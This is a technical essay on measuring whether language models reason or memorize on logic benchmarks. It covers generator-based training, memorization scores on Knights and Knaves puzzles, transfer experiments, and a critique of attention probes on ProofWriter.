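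Researchers also train and test on the same generators. *LoGRA* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning methods, uses eight Reasoning Gym tasks, with 5,000 candidate training problems and 25 test problems for each. Filtering out duplicates and overlaps removed 666 training problems and four of the 25 test problems from a sentence-reordering task, so repeats can be common even in a modest sample. The filter keeps training problems out of the test, but the remaining test problems still come from the generator the model trained on. Such a test is adequate for comparing training methods, but it doesn't show whether the model reasons better on problems from other sources.

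Morishita and colleagues also designed FLD×2 as training data, so a model that does well on new FLD×2 problems may have practised on thousands of others. Sileo, Lacombe and Kachler (2026), in *REASONING CORE*, released 50 more generators and about 10 billion tokens of their output. One generator builds theories with a chosen proof depth and produces questions about whether a statement is true, false or unknown, much as ProofWriter does. Another produces questions about which premises a conclusion needs. A model trained on those questions has practised identifying the sentences in a proof, which many probing studies look for inside models.

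Even a small model can learn some of these tasks quickly. Sileo and colleagues trained SmolLM2-360M, a 360-million-parameter model, separately on each of 95 Reasoning Gym tasks. After 300 training updates, it earned at least 90 percent of the possible reward on six of them, including one on propositional logic. Training on tasks it mastered did not improve its performance on other benchmarks more than training on tasks it only partly learned.

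A model can also learn a generator's mistakes. Sileo and colleagues found serious defects in 13 of 105 Reasoning Gym tasks and in nine SynLogic generators. One Reasoning Gym program gives full marks for any answer that isn't blank, and one SynLogic generator can display constraints that contradict its stored solution. A model that has practised on the second might learn to give the expected wrong answer, while a model that reasons correctly would lose marks. (Sileo and colleagues were auditing competitors of their own library, which they had corrected repeatedly, so the counts are not a fair ranking of quality.)

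### Measuring memorization with Knights and Knaves

To find out what practice on a generator teaches, Xie and colleagues fine-tuned models on Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. Here is a small example:

- Ann says, "Bob is a knave."
- Bob says, "We are both knights."

If Ann were a knave, her statement would be false and Bob would be a knight. Bob's statement would then be true, which would make Ann a knight and contradict the assumption. So Ann is a knight and Bob is a knave.

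The generator gives each person a random statement, built from claims about who is a knight or a knave and the operations "and", "or", "not", "if" and "if and only if". If *B*ᵢ means that person *i* is a knight and *S*ᵢ is that person's statement, a solution must make this formula true:

(*B*₁ ⇔ *S*₁) ∧ (*B*₂ ⇔ *S*₂) ∧ … ∧ (*B*ₙ ⇔ *S*ₙ)

A solver finds the solution, and another program writes out the reasoning. The generator can also alter a finished puzzle in six ways. Two change the logic by replacing either a whole statement or one claim inside it, and the generator makes sure that the solution changes too. The other four change the language by using unusual personal names, renaming the two roles, reordering the statements, or swapping the roles so that knights lie and knaves tell the truth.

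In the example, suppose Bob instead says "At least one of us is a knight." Ann can no longer be a knight, because Bob would then be a knave who had made a true statement. So Ann is a knave and Bob is a knight. A model that repeated the stored answer would now be wrong about both.

Xie and colleagues use such pairs to calculate a memorization score:

score = accuracy × (1 − consistency)

Accuracy is the share of original puzzles the model solves, and consistency is the share of those that it still solves after the change. If a model solves 90 of 100 puzzles but only 54 of those 90 after the change, its consistency is 0.6 and its score is 0.9 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.36. The score is therefore the share of all puzzles that the model solves only in their original form.

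The score is only informative alongside the accuracy, as these invented results for 100 puzzles show:

| Model | Original solved | Both versions solved | Memorization score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorized most answers | 90 | 18 | 0.72 |
| Reasons well | 95 | 90 | 0.05 |
| Solves almost nothing | 6 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Has memorized nothing but often makes mistakes | 50 | 25 | 0.25 |

The last row shows that a model can score above zero without any memorization. If it solves every puzzle with probability *p*, whether or not it has seen the puzzle before, its expected score is *p*(1 − *p*), which can be as high as 0.25. A tester should therefore compare the score on training puzzles with the score on new ones. Xie and colleagues did this and generally found higher scores on the training puzzles.

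### Memorization and generalization rose together

Xie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3-8B and GPT-4o-mini on up to 1,000 puzzles for each group size from two to eight people. They trained some versions on worked solutions and others on only the answers. GPT-4o-mini learned to solve nearly all of the easier training puzzles. For eight-person training puzzles, the memorization score was about 0.5 under several kinds of change to the puzzles. This is good evidence of memorization, because occasional mistakes could produce a score of only 0.25.

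Changes to the logic hurt the models more than most changes to the language, except for the role swap, after which the models solved almost none of the puzzles. Random guessing would solve one in eight puzzles with three people, so near-zero accuracy suggests a systematic error. Xie and colleagues think that the models ignored the new definition because they associate knights with honesty. Fine-tuning may have strengthened this association, because knights told the truth in every training puzzle. Either way, a low score after the role swap shows that a model reads "knight" and "knave" in a fixed way, not necessarily that it memorized solutions.

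But the models also got better at new puzzles. Training on one group size usually improved accuracy on the others, including larger ones, although the gains were smaller for puzzles with seven or eight people. In the clearest result, GPT-4o-mini trained on 10,000 eight-person puzzles with answers only, then solved 52 percent of new eight-person puzzles, up from almost none, and about 90 percent of those with four or five people.

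Memorized problems can't explain this, because eight-person puzzles almost never repeat. Surface cues are also a poor explanation, since the model must identify all eight roles to get a puzzle right. If its errors on the roles were independent, it would need to get each role right 92 percent of the time to solve 52 percent of the puzzles, and a cue that strong is possible but unlikely. Still, all the puzzles came from one sampler, so the experiment doesn't test whether the method works on puzzles with different statistical patterns.

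The memorization score rose during training, even though the model failed a smaller share of its solved puzzles once they were changed. This can happen because the score also depends on how many puzzles the model solves in the first place. Suppose a model first solves 30 of 100 training puzzles and fails 80 percent of those after a change, and later solves all 100 and fails half of them. Its memorization score rises from 0.24 to 0.5, but the number of puzzles it solves in both forms also rises, from 6 to 50. A model with a high score may therefore still have learned more than the answers it memorized.

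Xie and colleagues also tried to predict which training puzzles a model would solve consistently. A classifier based on simple features, such as word counts and text length, scored between 0.63 and 0.79 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A puzzle's text therefore partly predicts whether a model will rely on memory or reasoning, though not reliably.

### Wrong answers and a probe

In an experiment that is harder to interpret, Xie and colleagues trained Llama3-8B on puzzles whose answers were all wrong, and its accuracy on new puzzles still improved. Memorized answers can't have caused this. Each wrong answer changed the roles of a random number of people, from one to everyone, and the researchers suggest that the model learned from the roles that were still correct.

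This explanation is doubtful. If each number of wrong roles is equally likely, an average of three out of five are wrong, so the answers are misleading more often than not. The model may instead have learned the form of a good answer, although the prompt already included an example. The result also didn't carry over to GPT-4o-mini. Training it on five-person puzzles with only wrong answers didn't improve it and made it worse on smaller puzzles.

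In the other experiment, they probed Llama3-8B after training it on answers alone. They gave the model 200 correct and 200 incorrect statements about puzzles, and trained a simple classifier on each layer's activations to tell them apart. The classifier's accuracy was nearly perfect around layers 14 and 15, and higher than for the original model. For puzzles with more people, it became accurate only in later layers.

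However, they scored the classifier on the same 400 statements they had trained it on. Each layer of Llama3-8B produces 4,096 values per word, and a linear classifier with more inputs than examples can usually fit any set of labels. Near-perfect accuracy is therefore weak evidence by itself. The lower accuracy in early layers and in the original model suggests that fine-tuning changed something, but the classifier would have to be tested on new statements to show what the activations contain.

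### Training on half of a benchmark

Spiesberger and colleagues looked at the same question using three existing benchmarks: MuSR, whose murder mysteries come from automatically generated logic trees; ZebraLogic; and MBPP, a set of short programming problems. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on half of each benchmark's problems, with worked answers written by Claude Opus 4.5. Each time, they tested the model on both halves and on a benchmark from a related field.

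| Benchmark | Before, % correct | Trained half, % correct | Other half, % correct | Related benchmark, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66.0 | 87.9 | 87.3 | TrueDetective: 28.3, 27.7 |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9 | 48.4 | 43.4 | ARC Challenge: 50.1, 49.5 |
| MBPP | 46.4 | 63.0 | 48.8 | HumanEval: 55.3, 49.2 |

On MuSR, the model gained about 21 points on both halves, so almost none of the gain depended on having seen the particular mystery. On MBPP, nearly all of the gain depended on having seen the particular problem. ZebraLogic is in between, with a gain of 11.5 points on the trained half and 6.5 on the other. But at least half of ZebraLogic's puzzles were already in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data, so the other half was not really new to the model, and fine-tuning may have made it easier for the model to use what it had already learned from those puzzles.

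Spiesberger and colleagues then repeated the training with semantic duplicates, which keep the logic of a problem but change its text. On MuSR, these worked as well as exact copies. On ZebraLogic, paraphrased puzzles raised accuracy on their originals by only 2.3 points. When the training puzzles also had different names and shuffled clues, accuracy fell to about 28 percent on both halves, a drop the paper doesn't explain. Training on a renamed puzzle therefore didn't teach this model to solve the original, even though the two shared a solution.

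Spiesberger and colleagues conclude that the gains are mostly shallow generalization, because they rarely extended to the related benchmarks. Some of these benchmarks test that conclusion better than others. TrueDetective is a reasonable comparison for MuSR, since both involve solving mysteries. ARC Challenge contains school science questions, so there is little reason to expect practice on grid puzzles to help. On HumanEval, another programming benchmark, however, training on semantic duplicates of MBPP raised accuracy from 55.3 to 67.0 percent, a larger gain than on MBPP itself. They suggest that these duplicates were varied enough to require some generalization.

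A more realistic experiment had less clear results. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 on 10,000 ordinary examples, then trained another copy after replacing 5 percent of them with semantic duplicates of MuSR problems. The second copy scored 66.4 percent on the mysteries with duplicates in its training data and 54.4 percent on the rest. The first copy scored 50.0 percent on the whole benchmark. With only 125 mysteries in each half, the 4.4-point gain on the rest could easily be due to chance. The same experiment with Qwen3-8B showed no such gain.

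A small amount of benchmark-like data can raise the score on the problems it duplicates, but it is less certain to raise the score on a freshly generated test. A generator that supplies 13 percent of a training mix contributes a much larger share of similar problems, but none of these experiments measured the effect on a new test from the same generator.

### Which deduction data transfers

Juran and colleagues made a comparison that is closer to ProofWriter. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on 3,000 examples from one source at a time, then tested them on others. The models only had to predict the label. The main measure was how often a model preferred the correct label on problems whose answer is "true" or "false", so guessing scores 50 percent. These are the results for the smallest model:

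| Training data | FLD×2 | ProverQA | ProofWriter | FOLIO | ModalBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLD×2 | 82% | 64% | 91% | 61% | 53% |
| ProverQA | 62% | 80% | 93% | 63% | 54% |
| ProofWriter | 66% | 60% | 99% | 58% | 57% |
| New problems in the style of FLD×2 | 59% | 55% | 94% | 62% | 58% |
| Certified mixture | 63% | 60% | 78% | 65% | 61% |

The certified mixture contains equal amounts of nine problem types, which differ in logic and in the number of mandatory steps. ModalBench tests modal logic, which deals with what is possible or necessary.

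On FLD×2 and ProverQA, the model scored 16 points higher after training on the benchmark's own source than after training on any other source in the table. The test problems were new in every case, so a tester who used only fresh FLD×2 problems would see a score of 82 percent and could easily overestimate the model's general ability at deduction.

In the ProofWriter column, every training set except the mixture gives a score above 90 percent, but the negation cue from the previous section scores 94.5 percent on its own. The cue can't fully explain the 99 percent after training on ProofWriter, because that model must have correctly answered most of the questions on which the cue gives the wrong answer.

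Two other tests, made from libraries of problems for automated theorem provers, have weaker versions of the same cue. On one of them, TPTP, the researchers compared the 0.6-billion-parameter model trained on FLD×2-style problems with the same model trained on the searched mixture, in which they had adjusted the amount of each problem type. The two did equally well when negation gave the right answer, but the mixture was 8 points better when negation was misleading. This pattern reversed for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and returned for the two larger ones.

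The mixture did better than the FLD×2-style problems on most tests, including FLD×2 itself, and it still led by 6 points on ModalBench in the largest model (75 against 69 percent). The benefit came from the combination of problem types, some of which the FLD×2-style data didn't contain. The certified problems weren't individually better training examples. When Juran and colleagues replaced the certified deduction problems in the searched mixture with ordinary generated ones, no score changed significantly.

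The depth of the training problems mattered in a similar way. When trained only on problems with at least eight mandatory steps, the 0.6-billion-parameter model answered "unknown" to about half of the FLD×2 problems that had a proof. Its other answers were as accurate as those of models trained on a range of depths. Adding short proofs to the training data fixed the problem. The model had apparently learned when to answer "unknown" from the mix of problems in its training data rather than from the logic.

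The model picked up another habit from how the examples presented information. One problem type describes several possible situations, lists everything that is true in each, and asks whether a statement holds in one of them. After training on these, the model more often treated missing information as false on FOLIO problems where the correct answer was "unknown". Hiding some facts in the training examples reduced the error. The model had applied a convention that was correct in the generator's problems to text where it was wrong, so transfer isn't always a sign that a model has learned to reason.

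In a separate experiment, Juran and colleagues found much less transfer when they asked for proofs instead of labels. They trained the smallest model to write proofs and counted an answer only if it was correct and the cited premises were enough to establish it. They didn't check the intermediate steps.

| Proofs used in training | Certified monadic problems | FLD×2 | ProofWriter | ProverQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
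| Certified monadic problems | 63% | 17% | 10% | 12% |
| FLD×2 | 2% | 57% | 17% | 7% |

Both models did far better on problems from the source they were trained on than on problems from any other. Small model size and the difficulty of producing proofs in an unfamiliar format may partly explain this. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on problems from several logics transferred better to shallow problems, though still poorly to deep ones.

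The models also struggled with groups of three problems: a provable query, the same problem without one premise the proof needs, and a version with the query negated. Even with the best training mixture, the smallest model got all three right in only about a third of the groups. It usually still answered "true" after the necessary premise was removed. These groups are a useful test for a model that has trained on a generator's output, because it can't get all three right just by recognizing a familiar kind of problem.

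### Does practice count as contamination?

Srivastava and colleagues would not count most of this as contamination, because they regard a strategy learned from similar problems as genuine learning. That is sensible for a task such as sorting, because a model that has learned a correct method from a million examples can sort, and its score should reflect that.

Spiesberger and colleagues argue more broadly that a higher benchmark score may show only that a model has improved on problems like those in the benchmark, although people often treat it as evidence of better reasoning in general. They acknowledge that developers may be able to include every common type of task in training, in which case shallow generalization could be enough in practice. They respond that developers should say so if that is their goal, and that it is unclear whether even perfect performance on familiar types of problem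 would be equivalent to handling new ones.

The two positions are compatible if each score comes with a clear claim. A model can have really learned to solve one generator's problems without having learned deduction in general. Three kinds of follow-up test would help show how far the learning extends:

| What changes after practice | Result that suggests a general method | Result that suggests shallow generalization |
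|---|---|---|
| The sampler, with the same logic and similar difficulty | Accuracy stays about the same | Accuracy falls sharply |
| The depth, with text length controlled | Accuracy declines gradually, and less than without practice | Accuracy collapses just beyond the trained depths |
| The task, with the same underlying skill | Practice improves accuracy | Practice has no effect |

The first test gives the most direct evidence because it uses the same logic as the training problems. BERT failed it in the earlier experiment with two samplers, while Vompa and Tammet's deeper networks passed after better training. Both were trained on new problems from the generator, so such training doesn't by itself determine whether a model passes.

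A tester can also build a second generator for an existing set of tasks. *PuzzleClone* (2025) did this for SynLogic, producing 35,829 new puzzles. Qwen2.5-7B scored 9.0 percent on the original benchmark and 9.6 percent on the new version, so the two appear to be about equally hard for a model without special training. If a model trained on SynLogic did much better on the original, the gap would probably come from something specific to SynLogic's generator or wording.

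Tests on problems deeper than those in training are less conclusive. The improvement on larger Knights and Knaves puzzles is evidence of real learning, as is the fact that Vompa and Tammet's largest network solved many problems beyond its training depths. But failure is harder to interpret, because a model that knows the right method may still make more errors on a longer proof. A failure is more informative if accuracy drops immediately after the greatest trained depth and models that did not train on the generator's output show no such drop.

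Results from different tasks are mixed. *ArgGYM* (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B on freshly generated problems about arguments and exceptions, which more than doubled the model's success on new problems of the same kind. The model's overall scores on other logic benchmarks, LogicBench and Multi-LogiEval, did not change, and it did slightly worse on LogicBench's questions about exceptions. This looks like shallow generalization, especially since scores on those questions should have been among the most likely to improve.

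Sileo and colleagues found more transfer when they replaced 20 percent of a 3-billion-parameter model's fine-tuning data with problems from Reasoning Core. The model's score on DROP, a reading test that often requires arithmetic, rose from 33.1 to 41.7. Its scores rose by 1.7 points on a set of algorithmic tasks and by 1.0 on LogiQA, a logic benchmark. The same amount of data from SynLogic had almost no effect on DROP. Training on generated problems can therefore improve performance on other tests, but the gain depends on the generator and the test.

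A failure to transfer doesn't prove that the original learning was shallow, as the comparison between ZebraLogic and ARC Challenge shows. The new task in a transfer test has to require the same skill. For a model that has practised judging whether queries follow, a good test would be to ask which missing fact would make an unprovable query provable. The logic would be the same, but the model couldn't rely on a learned connection between the text and one of three labels.

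Even if the learning is real, unequal practice makes comparisons between models misleading. Suppose one model has trained on 35,000 Reasoning Gym problems and another has never seen any. If the first scores higher on a new Reasoning Gym test, the result may accurately reflect its skill at those tasks, but it is poor evidence that the model is a better general reasoner. If both models are open, a tester could fine-tune them on the same set of problems from the generator before comparing them. For closed models, a private generator with a different sampler is a better choice, as long as the tester doesn't publish its code or output before the comparison.

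## Recovering proof trees from attention on ProofWriter

Hou and colleagues looked for ProofWriter's proof trees in a model's attention weights to find out whether the model reasons or recalls. They expected a model that deduces the answer to draw more on the facts and rules in the proof than on the distractors, and to treat the facts at the bottom of the tree differently from the rule above them.

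Their main model was LLaMA 7B, which Meta released in 2023. They tested it with four solved ProofWriter questions in the prompt, and again after fine-tuning its attention parameters on ProofWriter questions and labels. Because of the ambiguity in deeper proofs described earlier, they used only questions of depth zero (48 percent of the questions left after cleaning) and depth one (24 percent).

### From attention weights to a score

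LLaMA 7B has 32 layers, and each layer has 32 attention heads that compute separate sets of attention weights. Even a text of 100 tokens therefore produces millions of weights. Hou and colleagues reduced them to a few numbers per statement:

1. Keep only the weights that link the question to the earlier text. A model predicts the next word from its last token, so for GPT-2, an older and smaller model that they tested on a number task, they used only the last token's weights. For LLaMA they used all the tokens of the question and took the largest weight.
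2. Average the result over the heads and over the tokens of each statement, which leaves one number per layer.
3. Drop the layers whose attention the model hardly needs to answer correctly. With four examples in the prompt, this removed 13 of the 32 layers and left 19 numbers per statement.
4. Train a classifier to predict from these numbers whether the proof uses the statement.
5. Give a second classifier only the statements that the proof uses, and have it predict each one's height in the tree.

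For a statement *S* and a layer *l*, the number is

*a*ₗ(*S*) = mean over heads *h* and tokens *s* in *S* of [max over question tokens *q* of *A*(*l*, *h*)[*q*, *s*]]

where *A*(*l*, *h*)[*q*, *s*] is the weight that head *h* gives to token *s* when it processes token *q*. (The printed formula has a second maximum where this one has a mean, but the paper's text and the released code, *MechanisticProbe* (2023), both use the mean.) Suppose there is one head, and the question and the statement have two tokens each. If the first question token gives the statement's tokens weights of 0.02 and 0.06, and the second gives them 0.10 and 0.04, the maxima are 0.10 and 0.06, and their mean is 0.08.

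Both classifiers use nearest neighbours. They classify a statement by a vote among the eight labelled statements with the most similar numbers, with closer neighbours counting more. Hou and colleagues chose this method because it has no trainable parameters, which limits how much the probe can learn about the task by itself.

They measured the result with the F1 score, which for each class is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). For the class "used", the precision *P* is the share of statements classified as used that really are, and the recall *R* is the share of used statements that the classifier finds. They averaged F1 over the classes and compared it with the result for a LLaMA network with random, untrained weights:

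score = (*F*_model − *F*_random) / (1 − *F*_random)

A score of 0 means the trained model's attention is no more informative than the random network's, and 1 means the classifier makes no errors. With eight statements in the text, the F1 for usefulness was 73.36 percent for LLaMA and 63.31 percent for the random network. The score is therefore (73.36 − 63.31) / (100 − 63.31), or 27.4 percent.

### What the probe found in LLaMA

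The table gives all figures in percent. The fine-tuned model answered every question correctly, so its accuracy is left out.

| Depth and number of statements | Accuracy, four examples | Usefulness, four examples | Usefulness, fine-tuned | Height, four examples | Height, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth 0, all | 81.72 | 57.21 | 49.08 | – | – |
| Depth 1, 4 statements | 95.12 | 44.83 | 48.14 | 93.34 | 96.22 |
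| Depth 1, 8 statements | 92.19 | 27.39 | 40.09 | 83.75 | 96.44 |
| Depth 1, 12 statements | 90.53 | 26.23 | 32.70 | 77.58 | 93.45 |
| Depth 1, 16 statements | 89.55 | 17.18 | 21.07 | 77.85 | 89.31 |
| Depth 1, 20 statements | 88.38 | 11.10 | 15.84 | 79.99 | 94.11 |
| Depth 1, 24 statements | 86.13 | 9.39 | 17.33 | 80.32 | 94.42 |

The usefulness score falls steeply as the number of distractors grows. With 24 statements, the F1 before normalization is 53.25 percent. If two of the 24 statements are used, a classifier that always answers "unused" would get 47.8 percent. The height score stays near 80 percent, but the height classifier receives only the statements that the proof uses. Recovering a whole tree requires identifying the used statements and then their heights, and the first step mostly fails in long texts. Hou and colleagues say they could detect the tree for most examples, which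 fits the short problems better than the long ones.

Hou and colleagues also ran the probe on the first layer alone, then on the first two, and so on. The usefulness score stopped rising at about layer 2, while the height score rose until the middle layers. The probe could recognize statements at height zero by layer 2, but those at height one only later. They conclude that LLaMA first identifies the useful statements and then performs the reasoning step.

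Fine-tuning raised both scores at depth one, which the paper interprets as the model following the proof more clearly. At depth zero, it raised accuracy from 82 to 100 percent but lowered the usefulness score from 57.21 to 49.08 percent, although the paper says the fine-tuned scores are always higher. So better answers don't always come with attention that is easier to read, at least after averaging over all the heads.

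### Height or sentence type

The height score has a simpler explanation than reasoning. In ProofWriter, a one-step proof consists of one or more facts at height zero and a rule at height one that applies to them. A probe can therefore predict a statement's height by recognizing whether it is a fact or a rule, without any information about the inference that connects them.

The released code makes heights easier to recover because it rebuilds each text with all the facts before the rules. In a proof with one fact, a sentence's height matches both its type and its order in the text. A program that only checked whether a sentence was a rule would get every height right in such proofs. LLaMA's attention does worse than that, with an F1 of about 90 percent on the longer texts.

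When the text has only two statements, one fact and one rule, the classifier gets a perfect F1 for height from the random network's attention. An untrained network can't have deduced anything, so the classifier must be using sentence order, length or some other feature of the text. The normalized score in this case is 0/0, which is undefined, but the paper reports it as 100.

With four or more statements, the random network's F1 for height is between 44 and 55 percent, about what guessing would give. Sentence order and length are therefore not enough to recover height from an untrained network's attention in these texts. But a trained network can distinguish "Anne is cold" from "If someone is cold then they are quiet" by their grammar, and its attention may well reflect that. The high scores show that LLaMA's attention differs between the facts and rules in a proof, which might be true of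 any model that can parse English.

Proofs with two facts are an exception because of an apparent error in the code, which keeps only one link of each depth-one proof. When a rule combines two facts, the second fact therefore gets the same height as the rule, and neither sentence type nor the real proof tree predicts every label.

Sentence type also complicates the result about layers. If height zero means "fact" and height one means "rule", then the used fact stands out in earlier layers than the used rule. That could be because the model starts with the fact and then searches for a rule that applies to it, or because a name is easier to match than an adjective inside a conditional sentence.

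### Matching words with the question

A probe can't find the statements used in a proof by their type, because distractors are also facts and rules. Shared words are a better clue. For the query "Anne is quiet" in the first section, the proof uses the fact "Anne is cold" and the rule "If someone is cold then they are quiet". The fact contains the query's name and the rule contains its adjective. One-step proofs about people typically have this overlap, so a text search can find the right statements along with some wrong ones.

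A keyword search could easily score higher than LLaMA's attention. Suppose a text has 24 statements, the proof uses two of them, and the search returns those two and four others. For the used statements, precision is 1/3 and recall is 1, so F1 is 0.5. For the unused statements, precision is 1 and recall is 18/22, so F1 is 0.9. The average F1 is 0.7, which, normalized with the random network's 48.4 percent, gives a usefulness score of about 42 percent, compared with 9.39 percent for LLaMA.

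Subtracting the random baseline doesn't remove the effect of matching words from the score, because trained models often give high attention weights to earlier copies of the current word and a network with random weights has no such tendency. Hou and colleagues knew that shared words affect attention. They averaged over each statement's tokens because the maximum couldn't distinguish statements with many words in common.

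The baseline also differs from the main test in ways unrelated to training, any of which could change the score. In the released code, the random network gets no solved examples, its attention weights are averaged over the question rather than reduced to their maximum, and the probe uses all 32 layers.

The averaged attention is imprecise even on depth-zero questions. The statement used to answer them is the query itself or its direct opposite, so a text search would nearly always find it, yet the F1 from LLaMA's attention is only 77.79 percent. A low usefulness score is therefore weak evidence that a model ignores the proof, because averaging over 32 heads could hide one that picks out the right sentence.

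### Does the model use what the probe finds?

To link the probe to LLaMA's answers, Hou and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of 64 to 128 questions and calculated the accuracy and both scores for each sample. Accuracy correlated at 0.71 with the height score and at 0.27 with the usefulness score. They conclude that the model is more likely to answer correctly when the probe can recover the reasoning steps from its attention.

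The correlation of 0.71 between height score and accuracy is substantial, but some questions may lower both for another reason. Rules that combine two facts are probably harder for LLaMA than rules with one condition, and the code gives proofs that use them the wrong height label. A sample with many such questions could therefore score lower on both measures even if attention played no part in the reasoning. Calculating the correlation separately for proofs with one fact and with two would test this. The weak correlation between usefulness and accuracy is also surprising, since a model has to find the right statements before it can combine them.

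A second test was meant to change a sentence that the proof didn't need, for example by turning "Anne is kind" into "That Anne is kind is false". Samples with a height score below 70 percent lost about ten points of accuracy, while those with high scores gained about four. However, the released script always changes the first sentence, because it compares the text of each sentence with a proof that contains only labels such as "triple3" and never finds a match. If the proof needs that first sentence, the correct answer may change while the stored label stays the same.

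Only an intervention on the model can show that it uses a particular attention pattern. Hou and colleagues did this for GPT-2, but not for LLaMA on ProofWriter. They fine-tuned GPT-2 to find the *k*th smallest of 16 numbers. The "proof" was again one step, from the *k* smallest numbers to the answer. They then removed attention heads in two different orders:

- Removing the 10 percent of heads that focused most strongly on numbers of a particular rank, such as the second smallest, sharply reduced accuracy.
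- Removing the 40 percent that focused most strongly on a particular position in the list had little effect.

This is good evidence that GPT-2 uses rank-sensitive heads for the number task. The training lists were generated at random, and the 512 numbers used in the released code allow more than 10⁴³ possible lists, so memorized lists can't explain the result. But this evidence doesn't carry over to LLaMA, a different model that had to read sentences and apply rules.

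Before fine-tuning, GPT-2 never gave the right answer on the number task, yet its usefulness score was as high as 25.87 percent. LLaMA's usefulness score on ProofWriter was about the same with 12 statements and lower with more. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but GPT-2's result shows that a model can get a probing score in this range without being able to solve the task.

LLaMA's results on ARC, a multiple-choice science benchmark, are a further reason for caution. On questions with a one-step explanation, its attention separated useful from useless statements almost perfectly, with a usefulness score of 97.49 percent, but the model answered only 56.32 percent of the questions correctly.

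Others who cite the study tend to leave out these limits. The survey *Implicit Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes it as "mechanistic evidence that LMs indeed internally perform multi-step reasoning", although none of the ProofWriter proofs that Hou and colleagues probed has more than one inference step.

### What a leaked copy would do to the score

Hou and colleagues presented the probe as a way to distinguish reasoning from recall, but they didn't check whether LLaMA's training data contained ProofWriter. A leak could affect the probing score in different ways, depending on what the model learned from it:

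| What the model learned | Likely effect on its answers | Likely effect on the probing scores |
|---|---|---|
| The labels of particular questions | Correct on those questions | None, or lower scores |
| Which statements belong to the proofs of particular questions | Correct on those questions | Higher scores on those questions |
| How ProofWriter questions usually relate to their facts and rules | Better on all questions of this kind | Higher scores on all questions of this kind |

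In the first case, a model might recognize a question from a few distinctive words and answer it without using the proof. A low probe score could indicate this kind of recall, but it could also result from averaging over attention heads.

The second case is more awkward because ProofWriter includes its proofs, so a model could learn that a certain fact and rule go with a certain query. It could then attend to the right statements because it has seen them together, and the probe would recover a proof tree. A model could also learn the third kind of regularity without memorizing any question, for instance that the relevant fact usually names the same person as the query. A high probe score is therefore consistent with deduction, memorization, or reliance on such a regularity.

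Fine-tuning LLaMA on questions and labels, without proofs, raised the height score on 24-statement texts from 80 to 94 percent and nearly doubled the usefulness score. The model may have learned to deduce better or only to focus on the kinds of sentences that matter in ProofWriter. If the same questions had leaked into pretraining, they could have raised the original model's scores too.

Hou and colleagues say they drew the probe's questions from the test portion, but their released code mixes the training, development and test portions before sampling. About 70 percent of the mix comes from the training portion. The released script doesn't run the fine-tuned model, so it is unclear whether they probed that model on questions it had trained on.

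With no solved examples in the prompt, the original LLaMA scored between 49.6 and 50.1 percent at depths zero to three, which is what guessing would give. This is evidence against memorization, because a model that had memorized many of the answers would probably have done better, unless the unfamiliar prompt format kept it from recalling them. Two examples raised its accuracy to about 75 percent. With eight examples, it fell to between 52 and 54 percent at depths zero to two, which the paper doesn't explain.

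Four examples may be enough to reveal a shortcut. The code removes questions without a proof and those that depend on negation as failure, leaving only those that the theory proves or disproves. On a sample of the remaining questions, the negation cue described earlier gave the right label 94.5 percent of the time, so it might explain most of LLaMA's accuracy at depth one. A model that used this shortcut could still give high attention weights to sentences that share words with the question. The probe would then find part of the proof tree even though the model hadn't used the tree to answer.

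### Later work on attention in ProofWriter

Newer studies mostly look at models that write out their reasoning, so attention involving the written steps matters as well as attention between the question and the statements. *Improving Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning via Attention-Aware Intervention* describes three types of attention head in the last layer of Qwen3-8B. Anchor heads mostly link each token to itself, aggregation heads link many later tokens to a newly derived conclusion, and copy heads link a conclusion to the place where the model repeats it. The examples all come from a single ProofWriter solution, so they don't show how common these patterns are.

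The same study then changes the attention weights while the model is reasoning. When the model writes "Rule14", for instance, the method strengthens the link between that label and the text of rule 14 and can block its links to other rules. The study reports better accuracy on ProofWriter and other logic benchmarks. This is stronger evidence than a probe because the intervention affects the answers. It shows that the model benefits from extra help in finding the right rule, but it doesn't show that the model was already using those heads this way.

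*Unveiling Reasoning Thresholds in Language Models* (2025) compares attention in GPT-2 and Gemma 2 9B on one generated problem from PrOntoQA-OOD, which uses invented words such as "sterpus". GPT-2, which failed to write a correct proof, gave high weights to uninformative words such as "every" and "is". Gemma gave more weight to the words it needed next. The invented words make it unlikely that either model remembered the sentences. But with one problem and two very different models, we can't tell whether the attention pattern caused the difference in reasoning.

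*Revealing Algorithmic Deductive Circuits for Logical Reasoning* (Nguyen, Dang and Inoue, 2026) is a more systematic study that looks for the relevant attention heads on generated problems before using ProofWriter. In the generated problems, single letters stand for statements, and a rule might derive D from A. In their written solutions, four open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters were least certain when choosing a premise, deciding whether to add another, and choosing a rule.

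To find the heads responsible for each choice, Nguyen and colleagues made pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as a single fact, so that a different premise becomes the right choice. They ran the model on the altered prompt, but replaced the output of one head with its output on the original prompt. The head's effect is

effect = *P*(original choice, with the head's output replaced) − *P*(original choice, without replacement)

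averaged over many pairs. If replacing one head's output raises the probability of the original choice from 10 to 40 percent, its effect on that pair is 30 points. A large effect means that the head carries information that matters for the choice, which a nearest-neighbour probe can't establish.

The identified attention heads make up about 3 percent of the total. Disabling them reduced accuracy greatly on ProofWriter and PrOntoQA but only slightly on MMLU, the general knowledge test. Because the heads were chosen using new problems, a leaked copy of ProofWriter can't have determined the selection. The result also suggests that the models use some of the same heads for single letters and for English sentences.

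It is less clear that these heads are specific to deduction. The prompts for the logic problems require solutions in a special notation, with numbered rules and a running list of conclusions. Some of the heads may help the model follow this notation or copy from earlier lines. Disabling them would then hurt performance on ProofWriter and leave MMLU almost unaffected, even if they did no deduction. A task that uses the same notation but requires no deduction would be a better comparison than MMLU.

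## Probing on regenerated problems: controls and findings

A model can't have memorized the proof of a problem written after its training ended. Running the attention probe from the previous section on new problems would therefore rule out memorization by the model as an explanation for a high score. But the probe itself trains on hundreds of labelled problems from the generator, so it can learn patterns in the generator's output even if the model has never seen any of that output.

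### Cues that a generator gives a probe

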